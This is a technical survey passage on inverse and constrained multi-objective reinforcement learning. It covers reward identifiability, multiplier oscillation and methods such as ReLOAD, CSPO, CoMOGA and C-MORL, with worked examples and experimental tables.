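With an entropy bonus and no cost limits, the best policy has the Boltzmann form. Rearranging that formula gives the reward:

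$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that every function $v$ gives a reward for which $\pi$ is optimal, and that $\pi$ is optimal for no other rewards. The function $v$ enters the reward only through a potential-shaping term with $\Phi = -v$, so behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping.

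Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A problem with 36 states and four actions has 144 reward values. In each state the four action probabilities sum to one, so the policy supplies only 108 independent numbers. That leaves 36 values free, one per state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended this result to problems with cost limits in 2023. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the rewards that fit a policy are

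$$\beta \ln \pi \;+\; \text{any potential shaping} \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \lambda_j c_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0.$$

Each active cost adds a direction in which the reward can grow without changing the policy, because a higher multiplier cancels the increase.

Their example has one state and two actions. Action 1 has reward 0, action 2 has reward 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Without a limit, the agent chooses action 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. If a limit caps this probability at 75%, the agent chooses action 2 exactly 75% of the time.

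In a problem with one state, potential shaping only adds the same constant to both rewards, so an observer only needs to infer how much more action 2 earns than action 1. Call this difference $d$. Without the limit, 75% would mean that $d = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. With the limit, any larger $d$ also leads to 75%, because the multiplier offsets the excess, $d - 1.10$. The observer can therefore infer only that $d$ is at least 1.10. For the true reward, the excess is 0.90.

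An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that $d$ is at least 1.10, while one who doesn't wrongly infers that it is exactly 1.10. The same flatness stopped gradient ascent in the two-action example with a budget.

The entropy bonus also keeps the probability of every action above zero. Some other regularizers let the agent drop an action completely, and that action's reward could then be lower by any amount without changing the policy.

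### Weights on known rewards

In multi-objective problems, the reward functions are known and only the weights are unknown. Suppose $w$ and $w'$ both produce the policy $\pi$, with Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$. With an entropy bonus, $\pi$ is also the optimal unconstrained policy for both $\sum_i w_i r_i - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$ and $\sum_i w'_i r_i - \sum_j \lambda'_j c_j$.

Let $A_i(s,a)$ be an action's advantage on goal $i$, and $A^c_j(s,a)$ its advantage on cost $j$. By the Boltzmann formula,

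$$\beta \ln \pi(a\mid s) = \sum_i w_i A_i(s,a) - \sum_j \lambda_j A^c_j(s,a) + \text{entropy terms},$$

where the entropy terms depend only on $\pi$. Subtracting the same equation for $w'$ removes everything the two cases share:

$$\sum_i (w_i - w'_i)\, A_i(s,a) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} (\lambda_j - \lambda'_j)\, A^c_j(s,a)$$

for every action in every state the agent can reach. Conversely, if $w$ produces $\pi$ and nonnegative multipliers $\lambda'$ satisfy this equation, then $w'$ produces $\pi$ too.

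For example, an engineer might add an energy penalty to BRUCE's weighted sum and also keep the energy limit. Suppose the robot needs a total penalty of 0.03 per unit of energy to meet the limit. A weight of 0.01 with a multiplier of 0.02 then gives the same gait as a weight of 0.02 with a multiplier of 0.01. The weight affects the gait only when it is above 0.03.

Such cases are exceptions, because a few weights have to satisfy many equations. In the problem with 36 states and four actions, the policy has 108 independent numbers. A free reward function has more unknowns than that, but a dozen weights and two multipliers are only 14 unknowns. The weights remain ambiguous only if some combination of the rewards reduces to potential shaping plus active costs. This can happen with progress rewards. It can also happen with a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, if falling doesn't end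 the episode and the robot still gets the bonus, because the bonus is then a constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test that an engineer can run when the dynamics are known. The engineer builds a matrix whose columns are the reward formulas, the shaping directions and the costs. If the rank of this matrix equals the rank of the reward columns plus the rank of the remaining columns, behaviour determines the reward exactly. It also determines the weights if no reward is a linear combination of the others.

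An experiment tested this in a grid world with 36 cells and limits on the time spent in two rectangles. One set of features, with a weight for each of the 20 border cells, passed the test. The other, with a weight for every cell, failed because those weights can reproduce both a constant and the two costs. The table shows how much less return, including the entropy bonus, a policy trained on the inferred reward earned than the expert did.

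| Inference | Weights | Loss with the same limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the limits | 20 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Includes the limits | 36 | about 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The inference in the last row did fairly well under the original limits but did worst when those limits were removed. These runs used the expert's exact behaviour, so sampling noise did not contribute to the differences.

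Weights that are identifiable in theory may still be impossible to estimate from real data. In the unconstrained two-action example with $\beta = 0.05$ and $w = 0.7$, the agent chooses A 99.97% of the time. There is a 71% chance that 1,000 observed actions will all be A, and any weight above 0.7 would then fit the data better than the true weight.

### When the ambiguity does harm

If two weight vectors lead to the same feasible policy, ambiguity between them does no harm to the policy already trained. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by comparing the changes in a reward that can't be detected from a data source with those that don't matter for the reward's intended use.

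The weights may not be a reliable statement of the designer's values. In the BRUCE example, energy weights of 0.01 and 0.03 produce the same gait, so a weight of 0.01 doesn't mean that the designer cares a third as much about energy. Even when a single weight vector is best, its entries may depend on the learner's weaknesses, as Sorg and colleagues found with their simulated bird.

Reusing the weights can also fail. In the one-state example, an outer loop may return either $d = 1.5$ or $d = 4$, since both lead the agent to choose action 2 with probability 75%. If someone later removes the limit, the first gives 82% and the second 98%. Tightening the limit to 50% is safe, because it still binds under both rewards. But the observer who ignored the limit would infer $d = 1.10$, and an agent trained on that reward with no limit still chooses action 2 with probability 75%.

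*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar failure in navigation. A penalty just large enough to keep an agent out of a forbidden state in one environment may be too small in another, whereas a constraint rules the state out in both. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one can simplify inference by building constraints into the reward, and finds a trade-off between simplicity and generalization.

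Inferred constraints may also fail to transfer between systems. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference can recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. That set depends on the dynamics. A car with weak brakes has to avoid more states near a wall than one with strong brakes, so a constraint inferred from one car may not suit the other.

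Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's central theorem on transfer assumes that a regularizer such as the entropy bonus keeps every action's probability above zero, and that some policy strictly satisfies the limits. Under these assumptions, they prove that all rewards that fit the expert lead to the same policies under every budget and every small change in the dynamics if and only if those rewards are equal up to an additive constant. Weights that pass the rank test meet this condition, but potential shaping does not, because its effect on expected reward depends on which states follow each action.

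The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that a reward that fits the expert's behavior approximately can be very wrong. In their example, the expert receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Actions don't affect the next state in one training environment and barely affect it in a second. The reward with its sign reversed therefore fits the expert's behavior exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second, even though exact knowledge of the expert's policy in both would identify the true reward.

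In a new environment where the agent can choose to leave the rewarded state, it leaves 64% of the time with the reversed reward, rather than the 34% it would with the true reward.

### Conventions, budgets and environments

The simplest remedy is to adopt a convention. Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes their common scale, and a penalty on large weights selects one vector among those that fit. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents one such method, a quadratic program that infers normalized weights from an expert's actions. The convention makes the answer unique and easier to compare between runs, but it adds no evidence for the chosen weights over others that fit.

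A convention can recover the true reward if the true reward satisfies it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the condition that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. An engineer might know, for instance, that doing nothing always earns zero reward. The condition supplies one equation per state, which matches the number of values that potential shaping leaves free. However, it doesn't remove the ambiguity from active costs.

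Changing the budget can help identify the weights. In the one-state example, raising the cap from 75% to 95% makes the limit inactive. The agent then chooses action 2 with probability 0.88, from which the observer can infer that $d$ is 2. Lowering the cap would give no information about $d$. An outer loop could likewise score each weight vector under several budgets, which would distinguish $d = 1.5$ from $d = 4$ but require more training runs.

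Changing the environment helps resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned this result into a rank test, which also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

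Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) replace the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ between the shaping directions of two environments. The bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a windy grid world, rewards learned from two experts transferred better when stronger winds made the experts' environments more different. The constants in the bound can be very large, so the bound is more useful for choosing environments than for predicting the loss.

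*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets an algorithm choose the environment where the expert demonstrates. The algorithm picks the one that is most informative about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The paper measures how informative an environment is about a change in the weights by the average square of the resulting change in advantage, added up over a run. If the advantages cancel, as in the condition for equivalent weights, no number of demonstrations helps.

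They tested it on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments that differed unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126, compared with 0.196 when the expert demonstrated in each environment in turn. Learning a reward in a single environment gave 0.244, which was worse than the 0.200 from directly copying the expert's actions in one environment, so a reward does not always transfer better than a policy.

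In a second test with 100 mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that all the reachable cells were worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while the other comes from reward differences that none of the training environments reveal, and more data can't reduce it. Their experiments use small problems without cost limits.

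Demonstrations from several tasks or experts can help separate constraints from preferences. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which constraints learned from several tasks keep an agent safe on new ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers shared constraints and each expert's reward weights. If experts with very different priorities all avoid the same area, a constraint is a more likely explanation than a shared dislike.

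### Asking people to compare outcomes

People can also compare outcomes directly. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference in their weighted returns. Suppose one walk scores 2 higher on speed and 1 lower on smoothness, and people prefer it 73% of the time. Then $2w_1 - w_2 = 1$. If they are evenly split on a second pair, whose scores differ by 1 and −1, then $w_1 = w_2$, so both weights are 1. These weights can be identified even when a budget is active, because people are judging outcomes, not optimizing under the limit. But the answers describe what people value, so they belong in $F$, and the weights they imply needn't be the best ones for training.

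The problem gets harder if the rewards are also unknown. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies when noisy comparisons can identify several hidden rewards. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that each answer constrains only one weighted combination of the rewards. Their method therefore varies the weights from question to question. This requires a teacher who can answer as if their priorities were slightly different, which may be hard for a person.

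Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two runs are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the sum of the differences across objectives determines which run people prefer, and the spread of those differences determines how often they call the pair incomparable. With two objectives, answers to sufficiently varied questions identify the rewards, but not which reward is which or how strongly they conflict.

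With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers. For example, differences of $(2, -1, -1)$ and $(\sqrt3, -\sqrt3, 0)$ have the same sum and the same spread. The policy that is best for equal weights is still correct, and policies for nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal. A user who cares mostly about one objective has no such guarantee, because the learned objective may be a mixture of the real ones.

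Comparisons are even less informative about budgets, because checking a budget requires absolute costs. Suppose nine runs cost 1 each and the tenth costs 50, so the average is 5.9, over a budget of 5. A model that assigns the tenth run a cost of 6 ranks all ten correctly but puts the average at 1.5, within budget. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that standard preference models tend to make this error because a few very bad runs often dominate real costs.

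They also ask people to label each run as safe or unsafe, and train the cost model to put the estimated cost of unsafe runs at least a margin $\delta$ above the threshold. The higher estimates make the policy more cautious. But the labels don't determine how large $\delta$ should be, since a run that barely breaks the limit gets the same label as one that ends in a pile-up.

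## Instability and computing cost

Even if one weight vector is clearly best, training may never converge to it. A method that learns weights under cost limits updates the policy, the value estimates that guide it, the Lagrange multipliers and the reward weights at the same time. Changing any one of them changes the optimization problem for the other three.

Suppose a gait earns a return of 10 for speed and 4 for smoothness. With weights of 0.5 each, its weighted return is 7. If the outer procedure changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the correct value becomes 7.6, but a critic trained on the weighted sum still predicts 7 until it has learned from the new reward. Meanwhile, the policy keeps improving for the old trade-off. A critic with a separate output for each goal avoids this error, because the new weights apply directly to its predictions of 10 and 4. But as the policy adapts to the new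 weights, its speed and smoothness returns change, so those predictions also become outdated.

Multipliers cause the same problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) compares two agents. In SafeDQN, the critic learns the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, so a large change in $\lambda$ means relearning the whole critic. SafeDSR predicts reward and cost separately and applies the multiplier only when it chooses an action. In a two-room maze with costly cells, SafeDSR's rate of reaching the goal within budget rose above 60% in 500,000 steps. SafeDQN did far worse over the same number of steps but improved a lot with longer training.

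### Circling around the solution

Multipliers can also circle the solution without reaching it. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, show this with an agent that chooses between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing, and may choose the first at most half the time. If it does so with probability $p$, the Lagrangian is $p - \lambda(p - \tfrac12)$. With $x = p - \tfrac12$ and $y = \lambda - 1$, this equals $\tfrac12 - xy$. The policy maximizes it and the multiplier minimizes it, so together they face the problem

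$$\min_x \max_y\; xy.$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, where the agent chooses the first action half the time and the multiplier is 1. Gradient steps of size $\eta$ change $x$ by $-\eta y$ and $y$ by $\eta x$. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget, so it is well above 1 by the time $p$ has fallen to the budget, and $p$ keeps falling.

Every run in the table starts at $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.4$. A probability can't differ from one half by 1, but the steps are linear, so a start at $p = 0.6$ gives the same path at a tenth of the size. In the second column, both variables move at once. In the third, the update to $y$ uses the new $x$. The last column uses the optimistic updates explained below.

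| Step | At once | In turn | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.40) | (1.00, 0.40) | (1.00, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.80) | (0.84, 0.74) | (0.68, 0.80) |
| 3 | (0.52, 1.14) | (0.55, 0.95) | (0.20, 0.94) |
| 4 | (0.07, 1.34) | (0.16, 1.02) | (−0.24, 0.83) |
| 5 | (−0.47, 1.37) | (−0.24, 0.92) | (−0.52, 0.56) |
| Distance from the solution after 10 steps | 2.10 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

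Updating both variables at once multiplies the distance from the solution by 1.08 at every step, and the path spirals outwards. Updating them in turn makes the path loop around the solution about once every 16 steps, at a distance that stays between 0.91 and 1.12.

The average position is much closer to the solution, within 0.07 after 100 alternating steps. Many guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to this average, but the average is of little use for neural networks. On the two-action problem, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average converged when the policy was a table of probabilities, but not when the policy was a network and they averaged its parameters.

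Averaging results over random seeds can also hide the circling. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged learning curve looked stable because the runs were at different points in the cycle. In a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

### Separate time scales

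The usual remedy for instability is to update some variables much more slowly than others. The value estimates change fastest, followed by the policy, the multipliers and finally the reward weights. Each slow variable then responds to faster ones that have nearly settled. Zeng and colleagues follow this principle by taking their smallest steps on the reward parameters.

Updating the policy and the multiplier at different speeds doesn't by itself stop the circling. In the $xy$ problem, lowering the multiplier's step size from 0.4 to 0.04 lengthens each loop from 16 steps to about 50, but the path still doesn't spiral inward. Without an entropy bonus, the policy has no fixed value to approach, because the best $p$ is 1 when the multiplier is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1.

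An entropy bonus can make the updates converge. Near $p = \tfrac12$, a bonus with coefficient 0.125 adds about $x^2/4$ to the policy's loss, so the policy's best response is $x = -2y$. If the policy reaches that response before each multiplier step of size 0.1, the step changes $y$ to $y - 0.2y = 0.8y$, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fifth.

However, slow variables need long training. If the multipliers took ten policy updates to respond to a change and the weights took 100, BRUCE's 2,000 updates would leave time for about 20 changes of the weights. A slow multiplier also reacts late to constraint violations, so they can last longer.

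### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For a multiplier, the update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(2C_k - C_{k-1} - b)\big),$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of the current policy and $C_{k-1}$ that of the previous one. Suppose a gait used 66 joules before the last update and uses 63 now, with a budget of 60. The ordinary rule would raise the multiplier in proportion to the excess of 3. The optimistic rule extends the trend to 60 joules and leaves the multiplier alone. This anticipation bends the path inwards, as the last column of the table shows.

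Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player and one ordinary player never converge on some problems, including $xy$. Correcting only the multiplier's update is therefore not enough to stop the circling, and the policy's learning algorithm needs the same correction.

For a neural network policy, ReLOAD applies the correction to the value estimates. It keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the same states and actions, so the main extra memory is one network. Reusing the stored gradient from the previous batch is simpler. This worked nearly as well in the two-action problem, where all batches look alike, but did much worse on larger tasks.

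Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on five simulated tasks, chosen because ordinary agents oscillate on them, with eight seeds each. ReLOAD achieved a higher average penalized reward than every alternative, including a controlled multiplier and a multiplier fixed at its estimated best value. On the walker task, the ordinary method usually ended up either lying down or walking upright and exceeding the limit, while ReLOAD learned to walk on its knees. On the tasks that Calian and colleagues had used for MetaL, ReLOAD was at least as good as MetaL and the other baselines in nearly all settings. Moskovitz and colleagues found the constraint budgets in those tasks to be extreme, which prevents oscillation, so MetaL's results there don't show how well it handles oscillation.

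The convergence proof covers problems where the algorithm can optimize the occupancy measure directly, and doesn't extend to neural networks. It also requires the policy and the multipliers to optimize the same function. Max-min weights optimize that function too, so the proof should extend to them. But it gives no reason to expect optimistic updates to make weights converge when they maximize a separate outer objective $F$.

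### Multipliers in recent experiments

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute oscillation partly to the multiplier's delay and partly to how steeply the cost responds to the policy. The same push may barely reduce the cost in one region and overshoot in another. CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction whenever the policy is over budget:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{C(\pi_\theta) - b}{\|\nabla_\theta C\|^2}.$$

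Suppose a policy is 10 over budget and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the cost gradient has length 5, the correction is 0.12, and if it has length 50, the correction is 0.0012. With a learning rate of 1, either correction alone lowers the cost by about 3, or 30% of the excess. The correction disappears once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't change the solution.

The experiments compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, using five seeds. Each run had ten million environment steps and 500 training epochs. The table shows how many epochs a policy took to return within its budget after a violation, followed by the number of violations.

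| Task | PPO with a multiplier | PPO with a controlled multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 | 3.1 / 66 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 | 3.7 / 104 |
| Ant, limited speed | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 | 5.2 / 123 |
| Cheetah, limited speed | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 | 8.2 / 40 |
| Hopper, limited speed | 20.7 / 83 | 9.5 / 114 | 2.3 / 13 |

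CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier on all nine tasks and had fewer violations on seven. A competing method that only adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier recovered faster than CSPO on three of the speed-limited tasks, so scaling by the gradient isn't always necessary. CSPO also used one value of $\alpha$ for the speed-limited tasks and another for navigation, while each competing method used the same settings for all tasks.

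The ordinary multiplier was sensitive to its settings. A high starting value often led to overly cautious policies, and a low one could cause long violations or oscillation. Its learning rate also affected stability. CSPO ended with similar returns and costs for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but 0.1 made its policy overly cautious as well.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in tasks with several rewards. When they added multipliers to a method that normally works without them, legged robots had trouble staying within their limits. Learned reward weights would make staying within limits harder, since every change in the weights changes the right value of each multiplier.

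### What each scheme costs

The simplest way to choose weights is to try them all. If $m$ weights are multiples of 0.1 and add up to 1, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{m+9}{m-1},$$

which is 66 for three rewards, 1,001 for five and 43,758 for nine. At BRUCE's four hours per run, a single machine would need 11 days for three rewards and 167 days for five. Repeating every run with five seeds would multiply both figures by five.

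Gradient methods don't need to cover the whole grid, but most of them retrain the policy each time the weights change. The next table gives the estimated computation, assuming that 50 changes are enough and that a full training run takes ten million environment steps, as in the CSPO experiments.

| Scheme | Full training runs | Environment steps | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, three rewards | 66 | 660 million | none |
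| Grid, five rewards | 1,001 | 10 billion | none |
| Repeated training of two policies (the penalty method) | 100 | 1 billion | a second policy |
| Implicit differentiation, one policy per change | 50 | 500 million | a few vectors as long as the parameter list |
| One-step meta-gradient | 1 | 20 million | two or more gradients |

The last row assumes that the method collects a second batch of the same size to judge each update, which doubles the number of samples the run uses. Starting each inner run from the previous policy would reduce the training needed in the two middle schemes, but could lead them to follow a poor local optimum. Black-box searches also need a full run or a long stretch of training for each score. MAMO, for example, trains its task agent for 15,000 iterations after each choice of weight.

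Storing gradients takes little memory for robot policies. For a policy with 2.6 million parameters, one gradient vector takes about 10 megabytes, and a dozen take about 125 megabytes. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, a single gradient vector takes 32 gigabytes. The outer procedure can save memory by computing the goals' gradients one at a time and keeping only the dot product of each with the outer gradient.

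Few measurements of computing time exist. When He and colleagues ran the gradient-based weighting rule on a language model with two rewards, each training step took almost three times as long as with equal weights. For implicit differentiation, the closest figure comes from Kim and colleagues, whose method also solves linear systems with a matrix as large as the Hessian. They used ten conjugate-gradient iterations for each reward and cost, which took 13% to 18% of the policy update time. This suggests solving for the derivative takes much less time than fully training the policy. But their matrix comes from the policy's action probabilities and is easier to estimate than the Hessian of the return.

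The number of outer steps is the least certain part of these estimates. Fifty is plausible with a few weights and a smooth outer objective, but the theoretical bounds allow far more, up to $\epsilon^{-8}$ for differentiating a constrained training run.

### CoMOGA

One alternative is to train policies for many weight vectors at once and let the user choose among them. CoMOGA, by Kim and colleagues, does this with a single network that takes the weights as input. It does not use a weighted sum of rewards or a multiplier that carries over between updates.

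CoMOGA treats every goal as a constraint on the next update. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of goal $i$ and $e_i$ the most that this goal could gain from a step of the allowed size. The method looks for the smallest parameter change $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$g_i^\top \Delta \ge w_i e_i \ \text{ for every goal}, \qquad C_j + \nabla C_j^\top \Delta \le b_j \ \text{ for every cost}.$$

CoMOGA shortens any change that is larger than allowed. If the current policy already exceeds a budget, the update only reduces the costs, without using the goals.

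Suppose two goals have gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, both weights are 0.5, and steps can have length at most 1. A full-length step along the weighted sum raises the first goal by almost 10 and lowers the second by 0.53, because the first gradient is much larger. CoMOGA requires gains of at least 5 and 0.5. The smallest step that achieves them is $(0.5, 1)$, which is too long, so CoMOGA shortens it to $(0.45, 0.89)$. The first goal then gains 4.5 and the second 0.45. Multiplying one reward by 2 doubles both its gradient and its required gain $e_i$, so the step stays the same.

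Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version of CoMOGA converges to a Pareto-optimal feasible policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. They tested CoMOGA with five seeds on four navigation tasks and two legged robots, one with two legs and one with four. It stayed within every cost limit and had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks. LP3 matched it on the four-legged robot but did worse on the two-legged one, and exceeded a cost limit on at least one navigation task. On six other tasks without cost limits, CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on three. The shaded bands around its learning curves show only a quarter of the standard deviation, so some differences between methods look more certain than they are.

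Training on one navigation task took 17.5 hours, compared with 24 hours for LP3 and just under 17 for two weighted-sum methods. Finding the smallest change took about 0.014 seconds of a nine-second update. Most of the overhead came from the conjugate-gradient step, and the whole procedure used less than 2% of the GPU memory.

Once a policy is close to the Pareto front, it can move along the front only by giving up some of one goal to gain more of another, and CoMOGA rules out such steps. Kim and colleagues note that the trained policies may therefore cover only a narrow part of the front. The 2024 paper on CR-MORL, another constrained multi-objective method, also reports that its method outperforms LP3.

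### C-MORL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use constraints to do what CoMOGA rules out. Their method, C-MORL, first trains a few policies, usually six, each with its own fixed weights. It then picks the policies in the emptiest parts of the front and extends the front from there. Each extension step improves one goal while keeping every other goal at 90% or more of its latest value. A policy with returns of 100 for speed and 50 for smoothness may become faster as long as smoothness stays at 45 or above. The next step lowers that limit again, so the policy can slide along the front. (The 90% rule needs positive returns. If a return is −100, 90% of it is −90, and the current policy already misses the target.)

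When a user supplies weights, C-MORL returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, without further training. An outer loop could instead score every stored policy on $F$, also without further training, and would then need no weights. C-MORL uses constraints only to spread out the policies and has no cost budgets.

Every method in the comparison trained for the same number of steps. The table shows hypervolume, in units that differ between tasks.

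| Task | C-MORL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two goals | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 1.26 ± 0.01 |
| Humanoid, two goals | 3.43 ± 0.06 | 3.30 ± 0.05 |
| Ant, two goals | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 3.10 ± 0.25 |
| Ant, three goals | 4.09 ± 0.13 | 3.82 ± 0.43 |
| Building, three goals | 1.15 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Building, nine goals | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.28 ± 0.57 |

C-MORL comes first in every row of the table, though its lead on the two-goal ant task is much smaller than the noise. With nine goals, three of the five other methods didn't finish within 100 hours. C-MORL's running time is proportional to the number of goals, the number of policies it extends and the number of extension steps. One of the methods that timed out has a selection step whose computation grows exponentially with the number of goals.

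In its first stage, C-MORL trained six starting policies on the two-goal hopper with one million steps in total. Splitting those steps among 11 policies instead lowered the hypervolume from 1.39 to 1.32, because each policy got less training. Doubling the total number of steps raised it to 1.45.

### Successor features

Successor features reduce the cost of a new weight vector by reusing what an agent has learned about its environment. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(s,a)$. For a given policy, the agent learns how much of each feature it will collect after each action:

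$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big], \qquad Q_w(s,a) = w^\top \psi(s,a).$$

Computing values for a new $w$ then requires only a dot product with $\psi$. In multi-objective problems, the features can be the rewards, in which case $\psi$ is the critic described at the start of this section, with one output per goal.

The values are still those of the old policy. If one action leads to future returns of $(10, 4)$ and another to $(6, 9)$, the first scores higher with weights of $(0.7, 0.3)$, by 8.2 to 6.9. Changing the weights to $(0.3, 0.7)$ puts the second ahead, by 8.1 to 5.8. Switching to the second action improves on the old policy under the new weights, but a policy trained for those weights might do better. If the agent has several stored policies, it can choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If the value estimates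 are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored one.

SafeDSR applies this idea to changing costs. Girstl and colleagues trained it in a maze where the costly cells formed a diamond. When they changed the diamond to a large square, the agent adapted quickly by relearning only the part that predicts the cost of a single step. They also reversed the layout, so that the agent had to walk where it had learned not to. It still found a feasible route, but it generally did better if its feature network had first trained on positions from random walks through the maze, including the forbidden area.

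In mazes with two and three rooms, SafeDSR reached the goal safely more often than any other method tested. In the single-room maze, two methods with controlled multipliers had success rates above 80%, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. All these mazes were small and allowed only four actions. Girstl and colleagues warn that successor features are hard to scale to complex environments, where a linear combination of features may not represent the rewards and costs well.

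### What a fair comparison requires

A method that learns weights should be compared with a baseline that uses the same total number of samples, including those from every inner run, discarded weight vectors and any fresh data for the outer objective. Extra samples alone can improve results. In the C-MORL experiments, doubling the samples on the hopper raised the hypervolume by 4%, as much as C-MORL's lead over the next best method on the humanoid.

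The baselines should also include fixed weights tuned with the same total computation. A bilevel method that uses 100 training runs should be compared with the best of 100 fixed weight vectors, tested again on new runs so that luck doesn't inflate its score. A one-step method that uses as many samples as two runs need only be compared with the better of two. Comparing learned weights with equal weights, or with an expert's first guess, doesn't show that learning them was worth the extra computation.

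A study needs several seeds because individual runs differ, and it should show some individual runs next to the averages to reveal oscillation. It should also report constraint violations during training as well as after it. A policy that is feasible when training stops may have exceeded its constraint limits for much of the run, which matters on a physical robot.

| Comparison | Same samples for all | Tuned fixed weights or penalties | Seeds | Costs during training |
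|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMOGA | yes | no | 5 | yes |
| C-MORL | yes | no | several, with spread | no cost limits |
| CSPO | yes | no | 5 | yes |
| SafeDSR | yes | no | 10 | yes |

The ReLOAD study uses eight seeds, shows individual runs and includes a tuned fixed penalty, but it has only one task reward, so there are no reward weights to compare. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR but left most of the competing methods at their default settings.

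Of the studies that search for reward weights, Metoyer's comparison of two searches comes closest to meeting these standards. Both searches used the same number of training runs, and the finalist weights were tested again in new runs, but the comparison included no cost limits. Park and colleagues learned weights under real cost limits, but they compared their method mainly with equal weights and didn't report how much results varied between runs.

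Such tests take a lot of computing time. Suppose a bilevel method uses 100 training runs and is compared with a search over fixed weights that also uses 100. Repeating both with five seeds takes 1,000 runs, or about 167 days on one machine at four hours per run.
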